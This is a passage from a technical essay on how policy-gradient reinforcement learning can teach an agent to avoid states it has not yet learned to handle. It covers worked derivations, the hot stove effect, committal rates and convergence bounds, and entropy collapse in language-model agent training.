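Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, entering the room with probability $p = 0.5$ and choosing the good action inside with probability $q = 0.1$. On average, it stays out 50 times and earns 0.5 each time, enters and earns 1 five times, and enters and earns 0 the other 45 times. The mean reward is 0.3. After the trainer subtracts this mean, five attempts raise the probability of entering with weight 0.7 each, and 45 lower it with weight 0.3 each, for a net weight of −10. The 50 attempts that enter also make the good action more likely, because it earned more than the bad one. The agent therefore gets better at acting in the room while becoming less likely to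 enter it, and whether it ends up avoiding the room depends on which change is faster.

To compare the speeds, give each choice its own parameter, a logit (the logarithm of the odds). Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $q = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = p(1-p)(q-0.5), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = p\,q(1-q).$$

The first is negative until $q$ reaches 0.5. The second is always positive, but it is proportional to $p$, the room's visit rate.

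Dividing one gradient by the other shows how far entering falls for each bit of improvement inside:

$$\frac{dx}{dy} = \frac{(1-p)(q-0.5)}{q(1-q)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the logit for entering falls 2.2 times as fast as the logit for the good action rises. With $q = 0.01$, it falls 25 times as fast. Substituting $1-p = 1/(1+e^x)$ and $dq = q(1-q)\,dy$ separates the variables:

$$(1+e^x)\,dx = \frac{q-0.5}{q^2(1-q)^2}\,dq.$$

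The left side integrates to $x+e^x$ and the right side to $1/(2q(1-q))$. Therefore the quantity

$$x + e^x - \frac{1}{2q(1-q)}$$

stays constant throughout training, as long as training follows the exact gradient in small steps.

Entering is rarest at the moment when $q$ reaches 0.5, where the last term equals 2. If the agent starts with $p = 0.5$, then $x = 0$ and $x + e^x = 1$, so the lowest point satisfies

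$$x_{\min} + e^{x_{\min}} = 3 - \frac{1}{2q_0(1-q_0)},$$

where $q_0$ is the starting chance of the good action. Solving this gives the following values.

| Starting chance of the good action | Lowest chance of entering | Attempts per visit at the lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

An agent that starts with a 20 percent chance of choosing the good action is hardly affected, but one that starts at 1 percent effectively never enters the state again. When this starting chance $q_0$ is small, the lowest chance of entering is roughly $e^{2.5 - 1/(2q_0)}$, which shrinks exponentially as $1/q_0$ grows.

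After $q$ passes 0.5, entering becomes more common again. An agent that began at $q = 0.1$ is back to entering half the time when $q$ reaches 0.9. With the exact gradient, the agent always recovers in this example, but in general recovery can take exponentially long, as *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows.

Real training uses a limited number of sampled attempts, which makes the low point much harder to leave. If the agent again starts at $q = 0.01$, its chance of taking the good action has risen only to 1.4 percent by the time it enters the state once in a million attempts. The next million attempts would contain about one visit, which would almost certainly fail. When every attempt in a group stays out, the rewards are equal and the group contributes no update, so the agent is locked into avoiding the state for any training run of realistic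 length.

The starting value of $p$, the chance of entering, also matters. With $q_0 = 0.05$, an agent that starts at $p = 0.9$ never drops below about two thirds, while one that starts at $p = 0.5$ drops to 0.0005. The first agent initially gets nearly twice as much practice in the room, and its entering logit changes slowly because $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Faster learning inside the room also helps. If the learning rate for the good action's logit were five times that for the entering logit, an agent starting at $p = 0.5$ and $q_0 = 0.05$ would drop only to 0.26. Scaling both learning rates by the same factor only changes how long the agent takes to follow the same path.

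### The same structure in earlier and larger systems

Kakade and Langford (2002) described this kind of stall in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, using an environment with two states, $i$ and $j$, and separate parameters for each. The agent initially spent 80 percent of its time in $i$ and 20 percent in $j$. As it learned to stay in $i$, it visited $j$ less, which slowed its learning there. The share of time it spent in $j$ fell as low as $10^{-7}$, while its average reward stayed on a plateau. They followed the exact gradient, so sampling error did not cause the stall. They argued that the objective barely responds to improvement in unlikely states, even when the agent needs that improvement to do well. A gradient estimate of zero is then quite accurate in size but gives no information about direction.

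A language model that checks its own work makes a similar pair of choices. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split such a model's policy into a sampling policy, which writes reasoning and an answer, and a decision policy, which either stops or tries again, with one network doing both. In their derivation, the value of a decision depends on what the current policy does next, so trying again is worth only as much as the model's next answers. A model that revises badly could therefore learn to stop at its first answer.

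Zhao and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They set out to explain why reinforcement learning often teaches models to correct themselves, and in their arithmetic experiments the gain came mainly from better decisions about when to revise. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, and an answer may contain hundreds of tokens while the decision to stop counts as a single action. They conclude that the penalty restrains how the model writes answers far more than it restrains the decision. If entering a state such as the room also takes few tokens and acting well inside it takes many, the penalty could slow learning to act well there more than it slows learning to avoid the state, which would make the low point deeper.

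### What shared parameters change

The door example assumes that the choices at the door and in the room have separate parameters. In a language model, the same parameters affect every choice, so an update at the door also changes what the agent does in the room, and updates on other tasks change both choices.

A small extension shows how much this can matter. Let $\kappa$ be the dot product between the gradients of the two logits, each scaled to length 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 corresponds to independent parameters. The good action's logit now changes at the rate

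$$\frac{dy}{dt} = p\big[q(1-q) + \kappa(1-p)(q-0.5)\big].$$

If $\kappa$ is positive, training against entering also works against the good action. This could happen if both depended on a general tendency to take several steps before answering. If training starts at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, any $\kappa$ above 0.45 makes the good action less likely from the first update. The bracket stays negative as $p$ and $q$ fall, so even exact training never recovers. If $\kappa$ is negative, training against entering makes the good action more likely, but learning the good action then makes entering less likely.

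Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied the combination of shared parameters and on-policy training in *Ray Interference*. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. One shared parameter makes the agent favor the same action in both, so learning the correct action in one situation makes the agent worse in the other. On-policy sampling adds to the harm. When the agent succeeds in a situation with probability $u$, its gradient there is proportional to $u(1-u)$, compared with $1-u$ for supervised training on the correct action. At $u = 0.01$, the on-policy signal is 100 times weaker. In their comparison, about 20 percent of on-policy runs passed through a stretch where the rate of improvement fell to $10^{-5}$ or less. Using separate parameters for each situation or training on uniformly random actions removed the problem.

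Language models show interference of this kind on mathematics problems. For Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, the test was whether an update on one batch of problems changed the probability of correct solutions to other problems. To first order, an update on a problem $x$ with solution $y$ changes the log-probability of solution $y'$ to problem $x'$ by

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\big\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\ \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big\rangle,$$

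where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions that the starting model had produced elsewhere. After about 300 steps, the trained model solved fewer problems within 256 tries than the starting model did. The losses fell mainly on problems whose correct solutions had been unlikely to begin with.

Training also moved the model toward reasoning in ordinary language rather than code, because ordinary language had started out more accurate on the training problems. This shift happened everywhere, including on the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate. On Minerva, the success rate within 256 tries fell from 70.7 to 65.1 percent, though the single-try rate rose from 16.8 to 24.0 percent.

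These results are evidence of interference rather than learned avoidance, since the trainer chose the problems and the model could not avoid them. They do suggest that a habit learned where it is useful can spread to situations where it is harmful. Clipping did little to prevent this interference. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of probability changes beyond the clipping limits stayed steady on the training batch but kept growing on other examples.

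Shared parameters can also help an agent recover. Practice elsewhere could raise $q$ while visits to the room are rare, just as success on some obstacles carried over to others in the key-and-hammer experiments. Once $q$ passes 0.5, entering has a positive advantage, but its gradient still contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so an agent that has almost stopped entering may take a long time to start again.

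### When avoiding a state is right

A falling visit rate can be the right outcome. If both actions in the room earned 0, its best value would be 0 and the agent should stay out. This case is hard to distinguish from a room with a good action that the agent takes 1 percent of the time using only rewards and visit rates, because in both cases entering earns almost nothing and the agent soon stops. Telling them apart requires finding out what a better policy could earn inside, for example by starting attempts in the room and training the agent there.

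An agent may also rarely visit a state because it has never learned to reach it, not because it has learned to avoid it. Kakade and Langford give the example of a corridor of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead left and one leads right, toward the goal. An agent that chooses at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal.

A third case involves states that are dangerous only while the agent still makes some random moves. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give an example in the section *Q-learning* of their textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent crosses a grid from start to goal, and the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. It picks the move with the highest estimated value 90 percent of the time and a random move the other 10 percent. With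 four possible moves, it has a 2.5 percent chance of accidentally stepping off the cliff on each move along the edge, which adds an expected loss of about 2.5 points to the usual 1.

Sutton and Barto compare two methods, which both learn an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action. After the agent takes an action, earns reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, each method moves the estimate toward a target:

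$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a).$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Sarsa learns present values, which include the effect of random missteps, and it settles on a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning learns best values, which assume the agent will make no more mistakes, and it settles on the path along the edge. It receives less reward during training because the agent sometimes falls.

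Sarsa's caution is sensible here. The agent has already learned the right move at the edge, and the danger comes from randomness the experimenter added. If the experimenter gradually reduces that randomness, both methods converge to the shortest path. In the room, the agent does badly because it has not learned the good action. Less randomness would make this worse, because the agent now prefers to stay out and enters only by chance.

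Learning best values would largely solve the door problem. A Q-learning agent keeps separate estimates for the two actions in the room, so failures with the bad action don't lower its estimate of the good one. The agent still has to try the good action, but after a few successes that estimate passes 0.5 and entering looks better than staying out, even if the agent failed hundreds of times in between. Q-learning reliably finds the optimal values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and Sutton and Barto note that any method guaranteed to find optimal behavior in general has the same requirement. PPO, RLOO and GRPO instead learn from present values, like Sarsa.

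### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study people and organizations call a similar pattern the hot stove effect. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name to a cat that, once burned, will not jump even on a cold stove. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that any learner who repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and unfamiliar ones. They offered this bias as an explanation for behavior that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change.

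An agent corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates, because it returns to states it thinks are good and avoids states it thinks are bad. Suppose the first talk someone attends in a lecture series is dull. If the series is usually good, they may never go back and find out. If the first talk is excellent but the series is usually dull, they keep going and soon learn that it is.

The learner doesn't have to stop sampling altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first average was positive but only one more if it was negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected $2/12$, or about 0.17, because ten new samples dilute it. A first average of −1 shrinks only to $-2/3$. Across all learners the final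 average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of them end up with a negative one. The general result, for $k$ first samples and $n$ later ones, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_2] = \mu + \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1,\ \frac{k}{k+n(\bar{x}_1)}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean, $\bar{x}_1$ the first average and $\bar{x}_2$ the final one. The covariance is negative whenever a better first impression leads to more samples. The bias disappears in the long run, as samples accumulate.

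Careful reasoning doesn't fully remove the problem. Denrell shows that learners who update by Bayes' rule have correct beliefs on average, but most still underestimate the option. In one simulation with noisier payoffs, 57.7 percent ended up believing the option's mean payoff was negative, although all of them started from the correct assumption that only half of such options have a negative mean. Beliefs are still correct on average because the pessimistic learners have less evidence and so hold milder views, which a smaller number of strongly optimistic learners balances out.

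A state where the agent chooses badly at first is more like an option that improves with practice. In *Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020), even a learner who looks ahead and explores optimally comes to prefer options that start well and get worse over options with the same expected value that start badly and improve.

### Learning traps without bad luck

Psychologists have also found stable avoidance in tasks where outcomes involve no chance. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), they asked 101 people to play beekeepers. Players saw cartoon bees that differed in four features and chose whether to harvest honey from each hive. A bee was dangerous only if it had a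 particular combination of two features. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents.

One group learned what was in a hive only if they harvested from it, while the other group also found out about the hives they avoided. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5 percent of the time and the second 81.5 percent. Many in the first group seemed to have settled on a rule that used only one feature, such as avoiding every spotted bee. The rule seemed to work because it prevented all stings, but it also kept them away from the friendly spotted bees that would have disproved it. A computer model of the task made the same mistake. It did not make the mistake when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives, so the cause was which hives gave feedback, not the amount of feedback.

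More practice alone seems to do little. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) report in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* that in the 2018 version of the task, about 45 percent of people settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20 percent learned the full one. In one of their own experiments, none of the 19 trapped players who played a second round of 64 trials alone found the full rule, while about a third of those who watched the choices of a partner using it did. In five further experiments in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (2025), most trapped players again stayed trapped after watching such a partner. Exploration appears to help, since in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* young children tried more options than adults and understood the task better.

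This trap resembles the effect of shared parameters. The players treated friendly bees like dangerous ones, so they avoided bees they had never had a bad experience with. An update that discourages an agent from entering one bad room could also discourage it from entering good rooms that the model represents similarly.

### Where the analogy fails

The hot stove effect depends on a mistaken belief, but the agent at the door is right about the room, where its average reward is 0.1. It avoids the room because it lacks the skill to do better there, so a more accurate estimate would not change its behavior. The avoidance does not depend on an unlucky first visit, and it appears even with the exact gradient.

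The evidence from people is also mixed. Denrell describes good experimental support for the effect in individuals, but Rich and Gureckis note that the classic version, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. People may partly protect themselves by seeking information. In the bee experiment, players who got feedback only when they harvested chose to harvest more in the first block of trials than players who got full feedback. The policy gradient has no term for the value of information, so it makes visits to the room more likely only to the extent that they earn reward.

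Two things that protect people don't carry over to the door example. Denrell and March found that slower learning reduces the bias but also means staying longer with options that really are bad. Under the exact gradient, lowering the learning rate for both logits doesn't change the lowest chance of entering, though with sampled attempts it would make the agent less sensitive to a few unlucky ones. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021), people fell into the trap less often when losses were frequent. For the agent at the door, more frequent failure means a lower $q$, which makes the avoidance stronger.

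## Does more training undo the avoidance?

In the door example, training on the exact gradient always brings the agent back to the room, though it may take longer than any real run could last. Real training uses samples, so the outcome depends on the update rule and the step size. Some rules let an agent settle on a bad action and never try another. With the ordinary policy gradient, an agent with a single choice to make will eventually try the alternatives, but this can take millions of attempts.

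### What "divergence" can mean

People who say training "diverged" may mean that the policy ended up far from the best one, that runs from the same starting model ended with different policies, or that training broke down numerically, with gradients growing out of control and the model's output degenerating.

Learned avoidance leaves the policy far from the best one, since the agent at the door stays out for 0.5 when it could earn 1. Because attempts are sampled, learned avoidance can also make runs that began identically diverge. An agent that enters half the time and chooses the good action 10 percent of the time succeeds in one attempt out of 20. About 44 percent of such agents would have no success in their first group of 16 attempts, so their first update would differ from that of agents with at least one success. The gap can then widen because an agent that enters more often gets more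 practice in the room.

As an agent stops entering, the gradient for entering shrinks toward zero, so avoidance looks like training that has finished. Sudden jumps in the size of the gradient suggest a different problem, such as numerical breakdown.

### The exact gradient gets there in the end

The theory is clearest when the trainer knows the exact gradient and each action in each state has its own parameter. The policy is then usually a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* recounts that Agarwal and colleagues proved such a policy converges to the best one, and that later work showed its shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates.

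The constant in front of $1/t$ can be enormous. For a task with a single state, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the bound

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{5}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If $c$ is 0.0005, the low point for an agent at the door that starts with a 5 percent chance of the good action, then $1/c^2$ is 4 million. The bound for tasks with many states contains a similar squared term. But it only limits how bad things can get, so it doesn't prove that training is ever this slow.

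The 2021 lower bound proves this using a chain of states with at most three actions each. In each main state, the agent can stop and collect about 0.5, or pass up that reward and move on. An agent that makes the right choice in every state receives a reward of nearly 1 at the end of the chain. Nearly every state therefore presents the same choice the agent faced at the door. Until the agent has learned to act well in later states, moving on is worth less than stopping, so training makes moving on less likely.

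The delays compound. In the proof, the probability of the best action in a state keeps falling until the agent has nearly solved the state two places nearer the end, and the learning time grows to at least roughly the power 1.5 with each such step. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the next in this sequence takes about 32,000, the one after that 5.6 million, and the next 13 billion. The general bound on the number of updates is

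$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ the learning rate, $c_1$ and $c_2$ fixed constants, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ roughly how many steps ahead the agent's rewards count. The agent begins with equal probabilities for all actions, and its attempts start evenly across all the states. So starting attempts everywhere doesn't guarantee fast learning, at least in a task designed to be this hard.

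### Updates that commit too quickly

The natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown when gradients are exact, by rescaling each update so that the policy keeps changing where the ordinary gradient is close to zero. But if the gradients are estimated from sampled actions, these faster updates can lock the policy into a poor action.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrated this with two actions that always pay 1 and 0. Because their baseline of −1 is below both rewards, each update makes the action the agent has just taken more likely, even if it pays 0. They ran 100 agents for 200 updates at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 percent of the agents ended up on the action that pays 0. Chung and colleagues call this behavior *committal*.

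The arithmetic is easy to follow with a step size of 1. Suppose the two actions start out equally likely. One draw of the worthless action cuts the good action's probability from 0.5 to 0.12, and two more cut it to 0.04 and then 0.015. The chance of drawing the worthless action every time is

$$0.5 \times 0.88 \times 0.96 \times 0.985 \times \cdots \approx 0.41.$$

The product levels off because its factors approach 1 quickly, so about 41 percent of these agents would never try the good action, no matter how long training lasted.

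Noise in the updates doesn't explain the failures. In a second experiment, the three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent started with most of its probability on the worst action. Chung and colleagues compared baselines half a point above and half a point below the one that minimizes the variance of the update, so the variance was equal for both. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the action with reward 0.7, while every run with the higher baseline found the best action. The minimum-variance baseline also failed sometimes, but using the state value as the baseline did not. PPO's critic and group averages both estimate the state value, so they should avoid this problem as long as the estimate is good. A critic that lags behind rising rewards would set the baseline too low and could make the agent commit too early.

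### A test for permanent lock-in

Mei and colleagues turned this argument into a general test. Imagine that the agent happens to draw the same action $a$ at every step, and let $x_t$ be the probability that remains for all the other actions at step $t$. The chance that the agent really does draw $a$ forever is the product

$$\prod_{t}(1-x_t),$$

which is positive exactly when the sum of the $x_t$ is finite (and no single $x_t$ equals 1). If the remaining probability is $1/t$ from the second step on, the chance of drawing nothing else up to step $T$ is $1/T$, which goes to zero. If it is $1/t^2$, the chance is $(T+1)/2T$, which never falls below one half.

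The *committal rate* measures how fast the remaining probability shrinks. For algorithm $\mathcal A$ and action $a$ it is

$$\kappa(\mathcal A,a)=\sup\Big\{\alpha\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\,x_t<\infty\Big\},$$

or, in words, the largest power $\alpha$ for which $x_t$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best policy only if this rate is at most 1 for every inferior action.

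| Update rule | Committal rate | What happens with sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax policy gradient | 1 | Converges to the best action |
| Natural policy gradient | Infinite | Can lock in an inferior action |
| Normalized policy gradient | Infinite | Can lock in an inferior action |
| Natural policy gradient, baseline above all rewards | 0 | Wanders without settling |
| No update | 0 | Stays where it started |

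The ordinary gradient passes because its update for a sampled action contains the factor $1-\pi(a)$, which shrinks the update as the action becomes certain. The natural gradient cancels that factor. The normalized gradient also removes this slowdown, because it divides by its own length. The last two rows show that a low committal rate is not enough for learning.

Mei and colleagues proved that, without outside information about which action is best, an algorithm that is certain to find the best action closes the gap no faster than $1/t$, so any faster algorithm must sometimes fail. They suggest that this is why practical methods' results vary so much between random seeds, and why running several seeds and keeping the best one works. At Chung and colleagues' worst failure rate, 22 percent, three independent runs would all fail about 1 percent of the time. Running several seeds helps when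 failure comes from early bad luck, but much less when the starting model almost never takes the good action. In the key-and-hammer experiments, splitting a fixed budget into fresh starts made success less likely.

Mei and colleagues class PPO as a natural-gradient method, but their proof does not cover PPO with clipping, a neural network and a modern optimizer. Their main results also assume that each action always gives the same reward.

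### How long "eventually" can be

Later work extended the guarantee for the ordinary gradient to noisy rewards in *bandits*, tasks with a single state in which each attempt is one action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved convergence for constant learning rates that are small enough for the problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) proved that with any constant learning rate, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, provided that no two actions have the same average reward.

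The simulations in that second paper show that this gives little assurance for a run of limited length. The four actions gave noisy rewards averaging 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each run lasted a million steps. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged. At 100, one of ten was still far from the best action at the end, and at 1,000, three of ten were. Another run at 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered.

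A two-action calculation suggests why large steps are so harmful. Suppose the inferior action always gives the same positive reward, there is no baseline, and both actions start out equally likely. If the learning rate times that reward is 1, fewer than one agent in a million would draw only the inferior action for a million steps. If the product is 10, about 16 percent would. In that case, a single early draw of the inferior action cuts the better action's probability from 0.5 to below 0.01, after which it declines slowly. All of these agents would eventually try the better action.

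Some tasks need a smaller learning rate than others. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyzes a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. With two actions, a learning rate just below the gap $\Delta$ between their average rewards is small enough. With two good actions separated by a small $\Delta$ and many others that are much worse, the rate may have to be of order $\Delta^2$, which for a gap of 0.1 means roughly 0.01 instead of 0.1, up to constant factors. At higher rates, the policy quickly drops the bad actions but settles on one of the two good ones more or less at random. A wrong choice can last for a time that grows exponentially with the number of actions, which is very large for a language model.

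One response is to start with a small learning rate and increase it once the policy favors the best action by a safe margin. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) and the simulations above both suggest this approach, although most existing theory uses learning rates that are small or shrink over time.

The guarantees also do not cover language-model agents. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends them to actions that share parameters linearly, under conditions on how the actions are represented, but it still treats only a single choice. Nobody has shown that they hold for a neural network acting over many steps, where a bad early choice also keeps the agent from practicing the steps that would have followed a better one.

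### A group that never enters

When every attempt in a group stays out and gets a reward of 0.5, the group produces no update, so the avoidance remains unchanged. Even if the rewards for staying out varied, the group would provide no training signal about entering, because every attempt made the same choice at the door and the group's advantages sum to zero.

The avoidance grows stronger only when an attempt enters and fails. If one attempt in 16 enters and earns 0 while the others earn 0.5, GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.87 and gives each of the others +0.26. Averaged over the group, this lowers the logit for entering by 0.24 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, each such failure cuts the odds of entering by about 21 percent. After ten such failures, an agent that had been entering once in 100 attempts would enter about once in 1,100.

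The agent learns to avoid the room faster than it learns to act well inside it. If the good action starts at a probability of 1 percent, the agent needs roughly 220 visits before that action becomes as likely as the bad one. A visit that earns a reward of 1 would raise the odds of entering by as much as a failure lowers them, but at first failures outnumber successes 99 to 1.

The visit rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts so far. By the reasoning behind the committal rate, this decline is slow enough that the agent keeps entering occasionally, at longer and longer intervals. This form of avoidance is therefore slow to reverse but not strictly permanent.

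In a language model the freeze is only approximate. Attempts that all stay out still contain different text, and updates on other tasks change the same parameters, as when training on ordinary locks made the model less likely to use the hammer. A KL penalty pushes the model back toward entering if the starting model entered more often. PPO's critic doesn't guarantee the exact cancellation either. If an attempt stays out and does better than the critic predicted, staying out becomes more likely, even if no attempt in the batch entered.

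### Falling entropy and the Echo Trap

Researchers who train language models usually can't measure how often a model avoids a state it could have learned to use. They more often track entropy, which tends to collapse early and stay low in tasks with a single response, such as mathematics problems. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) cites Cui and colleagues (2025) and others for this pattern. Low entropy doesn't prove lock-in, because a model that has found the right answer also tends to give similar responses. But if the model is wrong, low entropy means it will sample few alternatives.

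In the RAGEN experiments on small games, agents often improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training on a bandit game, the agent's reasoning about its options varied between attempts. Later, the agent repeated the same phrases and its responses became nearly deterministic. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. Training reinforces a pattern that has earned some reward, so the model produces it more often and the next batch contains fewer alternatives.

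Rewards within groups sometimes became less varied long before performance fell. With PPO on Frozen Lake, their standard deviation dropped sharply around update 40, and the average reward collapsed around update 90. In the bandit game, the standard deviation reached its lowest point around update 70, while the average reward peaked around update 120. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both fell together near update 10, so there was no early warning.

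Large gradient spikes followed at around update 170 in the bandit game, 110 in Sokoban and 90 in Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues take these spikes to mark irreversible collapse, but runs of 100 to 200 updates may be too short to show that the collapse is irreversible. The spikes also indicate numerical breakdown, which learned avoidance alone would not produce. The earlier loss of variety is closer to lock-in, but none of the study's main metrics measures how often the agent reached particular states.

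A remedy that Wang and colleagues tried supports the idea that the loss of variety matters. When they trained PPO on only the half of the Frozen Lake starting points whose rewards varied most, the collapse did not occur. Keeping three quarters delayed it from about update 100 to update 140. In the simulated web shop, both PPO and GRPO kept improving without collapsing, which the researchers attribute to a starting model that already did well there.

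### Narrower choices after reasoning

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, measured variety in actions rather than in wording by computing entropy only over the tokens that specify an action. In ALFWorld, the household game, this entropy was generally lower when the agent reasoned before acting than when it acted immediately. They call this effect *exploration contraction* and argue that it makes policies settle too early.

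They then trained agents with and without the reasoning step. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and method | ALFWorld, with reasoning | ALFWorld, without | WebShop, with reasoning | WebShop, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 72.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5 billion, DAPO | 70.5 | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| 1.5 billion, PPO | 64.6 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 72.9 |
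| 7 billion, DAPO | 78.7 | 83.2 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 80.4 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 67.4 |

Removing the reasoning improved results in all eight comparisons with the group-based methods GRPO and DAPO, but worsened them in three of the four with PPO. It also lowered the scores of models trained only on examples by 10 to 20 points. So reasoning seems useful in itself, and harmful mainly when the agent has to find good actions by trial and error.

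Lower entropy is a plausible explanation, but it was measured after the model had written a particular piece of reasoning, so the measurement misses variation in the reasoning itself. Suppose the reasoning recommends the kitchen in half of the attempts and the bedroom in the other half, and the agent always follows it. The action entropy after reasoning is zero, yet the agent explores both rooms equally. Counting the different actions an agent takes over many attempts from the same state would show whether reasoning narrows exploration.

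To counter the avoidance, Zhang and Zhang had the agent write its action before its reasoning for the first part of training, then return to the normal order. For the smaller model, this raised the success rate from 73 to 83 percent on ALFWorld and from 57 to 64 percent on WebShop. A higher sampling temperature and an entropy bonus each raised it less.

### Entropy that rises again

An agent's entropy doesn't always stay low. In experiments on ALFWorld and WebShop, Li and colleagues saw it fall, rise sharply, subside and then rise again. It first fell as the model learned the required format for its actions.

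They explain the rise by interference between attempts. Successful and failed attempts in these tasks look much alike inside the network, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely can also lower the probability of successful ones. For a group with advantages $A_j$, the average log-probability of its attempts changes in proportion to

$$\sum_j A_j\,c_j,$$

where $c_j$ measures how closely the gradient of attempt $j$ aligns with those of the whole group. Because the advantages sum to zero, the total is negative when failed attempts align with the group more strongly than successful ones do. The model then loses probability on its usual valid attempts and spreads it over other text, so entropy rises. More varied attempts interfere with one another less, which lets the successful ones recover, until the policy narrows and the cycle repeats.

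So a narrow policy can widen again without any change to the training method. But the new variety wasn't obviously useful. While entropy was rising, agents repeated sentences and chose product options that did not exist on the page. These habits often persisted after the rise ended, because an attempt that completes the task is rewarded even if it contains repetition, and training then reinforces the repetition too.

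In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter model fell to zero reward on WebShop and finished training with a success rate of 0. When Li and colleagues added a loss that trains the network to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones internally, the same model reached 79.7 percent. This supports their account of the cause. However, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same algorithm gained only about 3 points on each task.

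### Restarting collapsed models

A direct way to test whether a narrow policy can recover is to continue training it with a good reward. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes programs. They first rewarded the model for confidence in its own output, which they measured in four ways. After about 100 updates, its responses had shrunk from around 7,300 tokens to 1,000 or fewer, and its entropy had fallen to between a fifth and a tenth of its earlier level.

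The experiment then switched to GRPO for 40 more updates, with unit tests as the reward. Models restarted from update 50, before the worst of the collapse, reached accuracies close to the 15.4 percent that GRPO achieved from the original model. The table compares those results with restarts from update 105.

| Confidence measure used first | Entropy at update 105 | Accuracy after restart from update 50 | Accuracy after restart from update 105 |
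|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.14 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Probability disparity | 0.13 | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Trajectory entropy | 0.08 | 14.3% | 13.9%, then down to 12.9% |

Two of the four collapsed models nearly caught up. The self-certainty model stayed behind, and the trajectory-entropy model improved briefly and then declined. The detailed results in the appendix are more hopeful than the main text, where Jin and colleagues conclude that GRPO cannot recover the performance lost in late checkpoints. They attribute the failures to a lack of variety in the model's samples, but that can't fully explain them, because the self-certainty model had slightly higher entropy at the restart than the two that nearly recovered.

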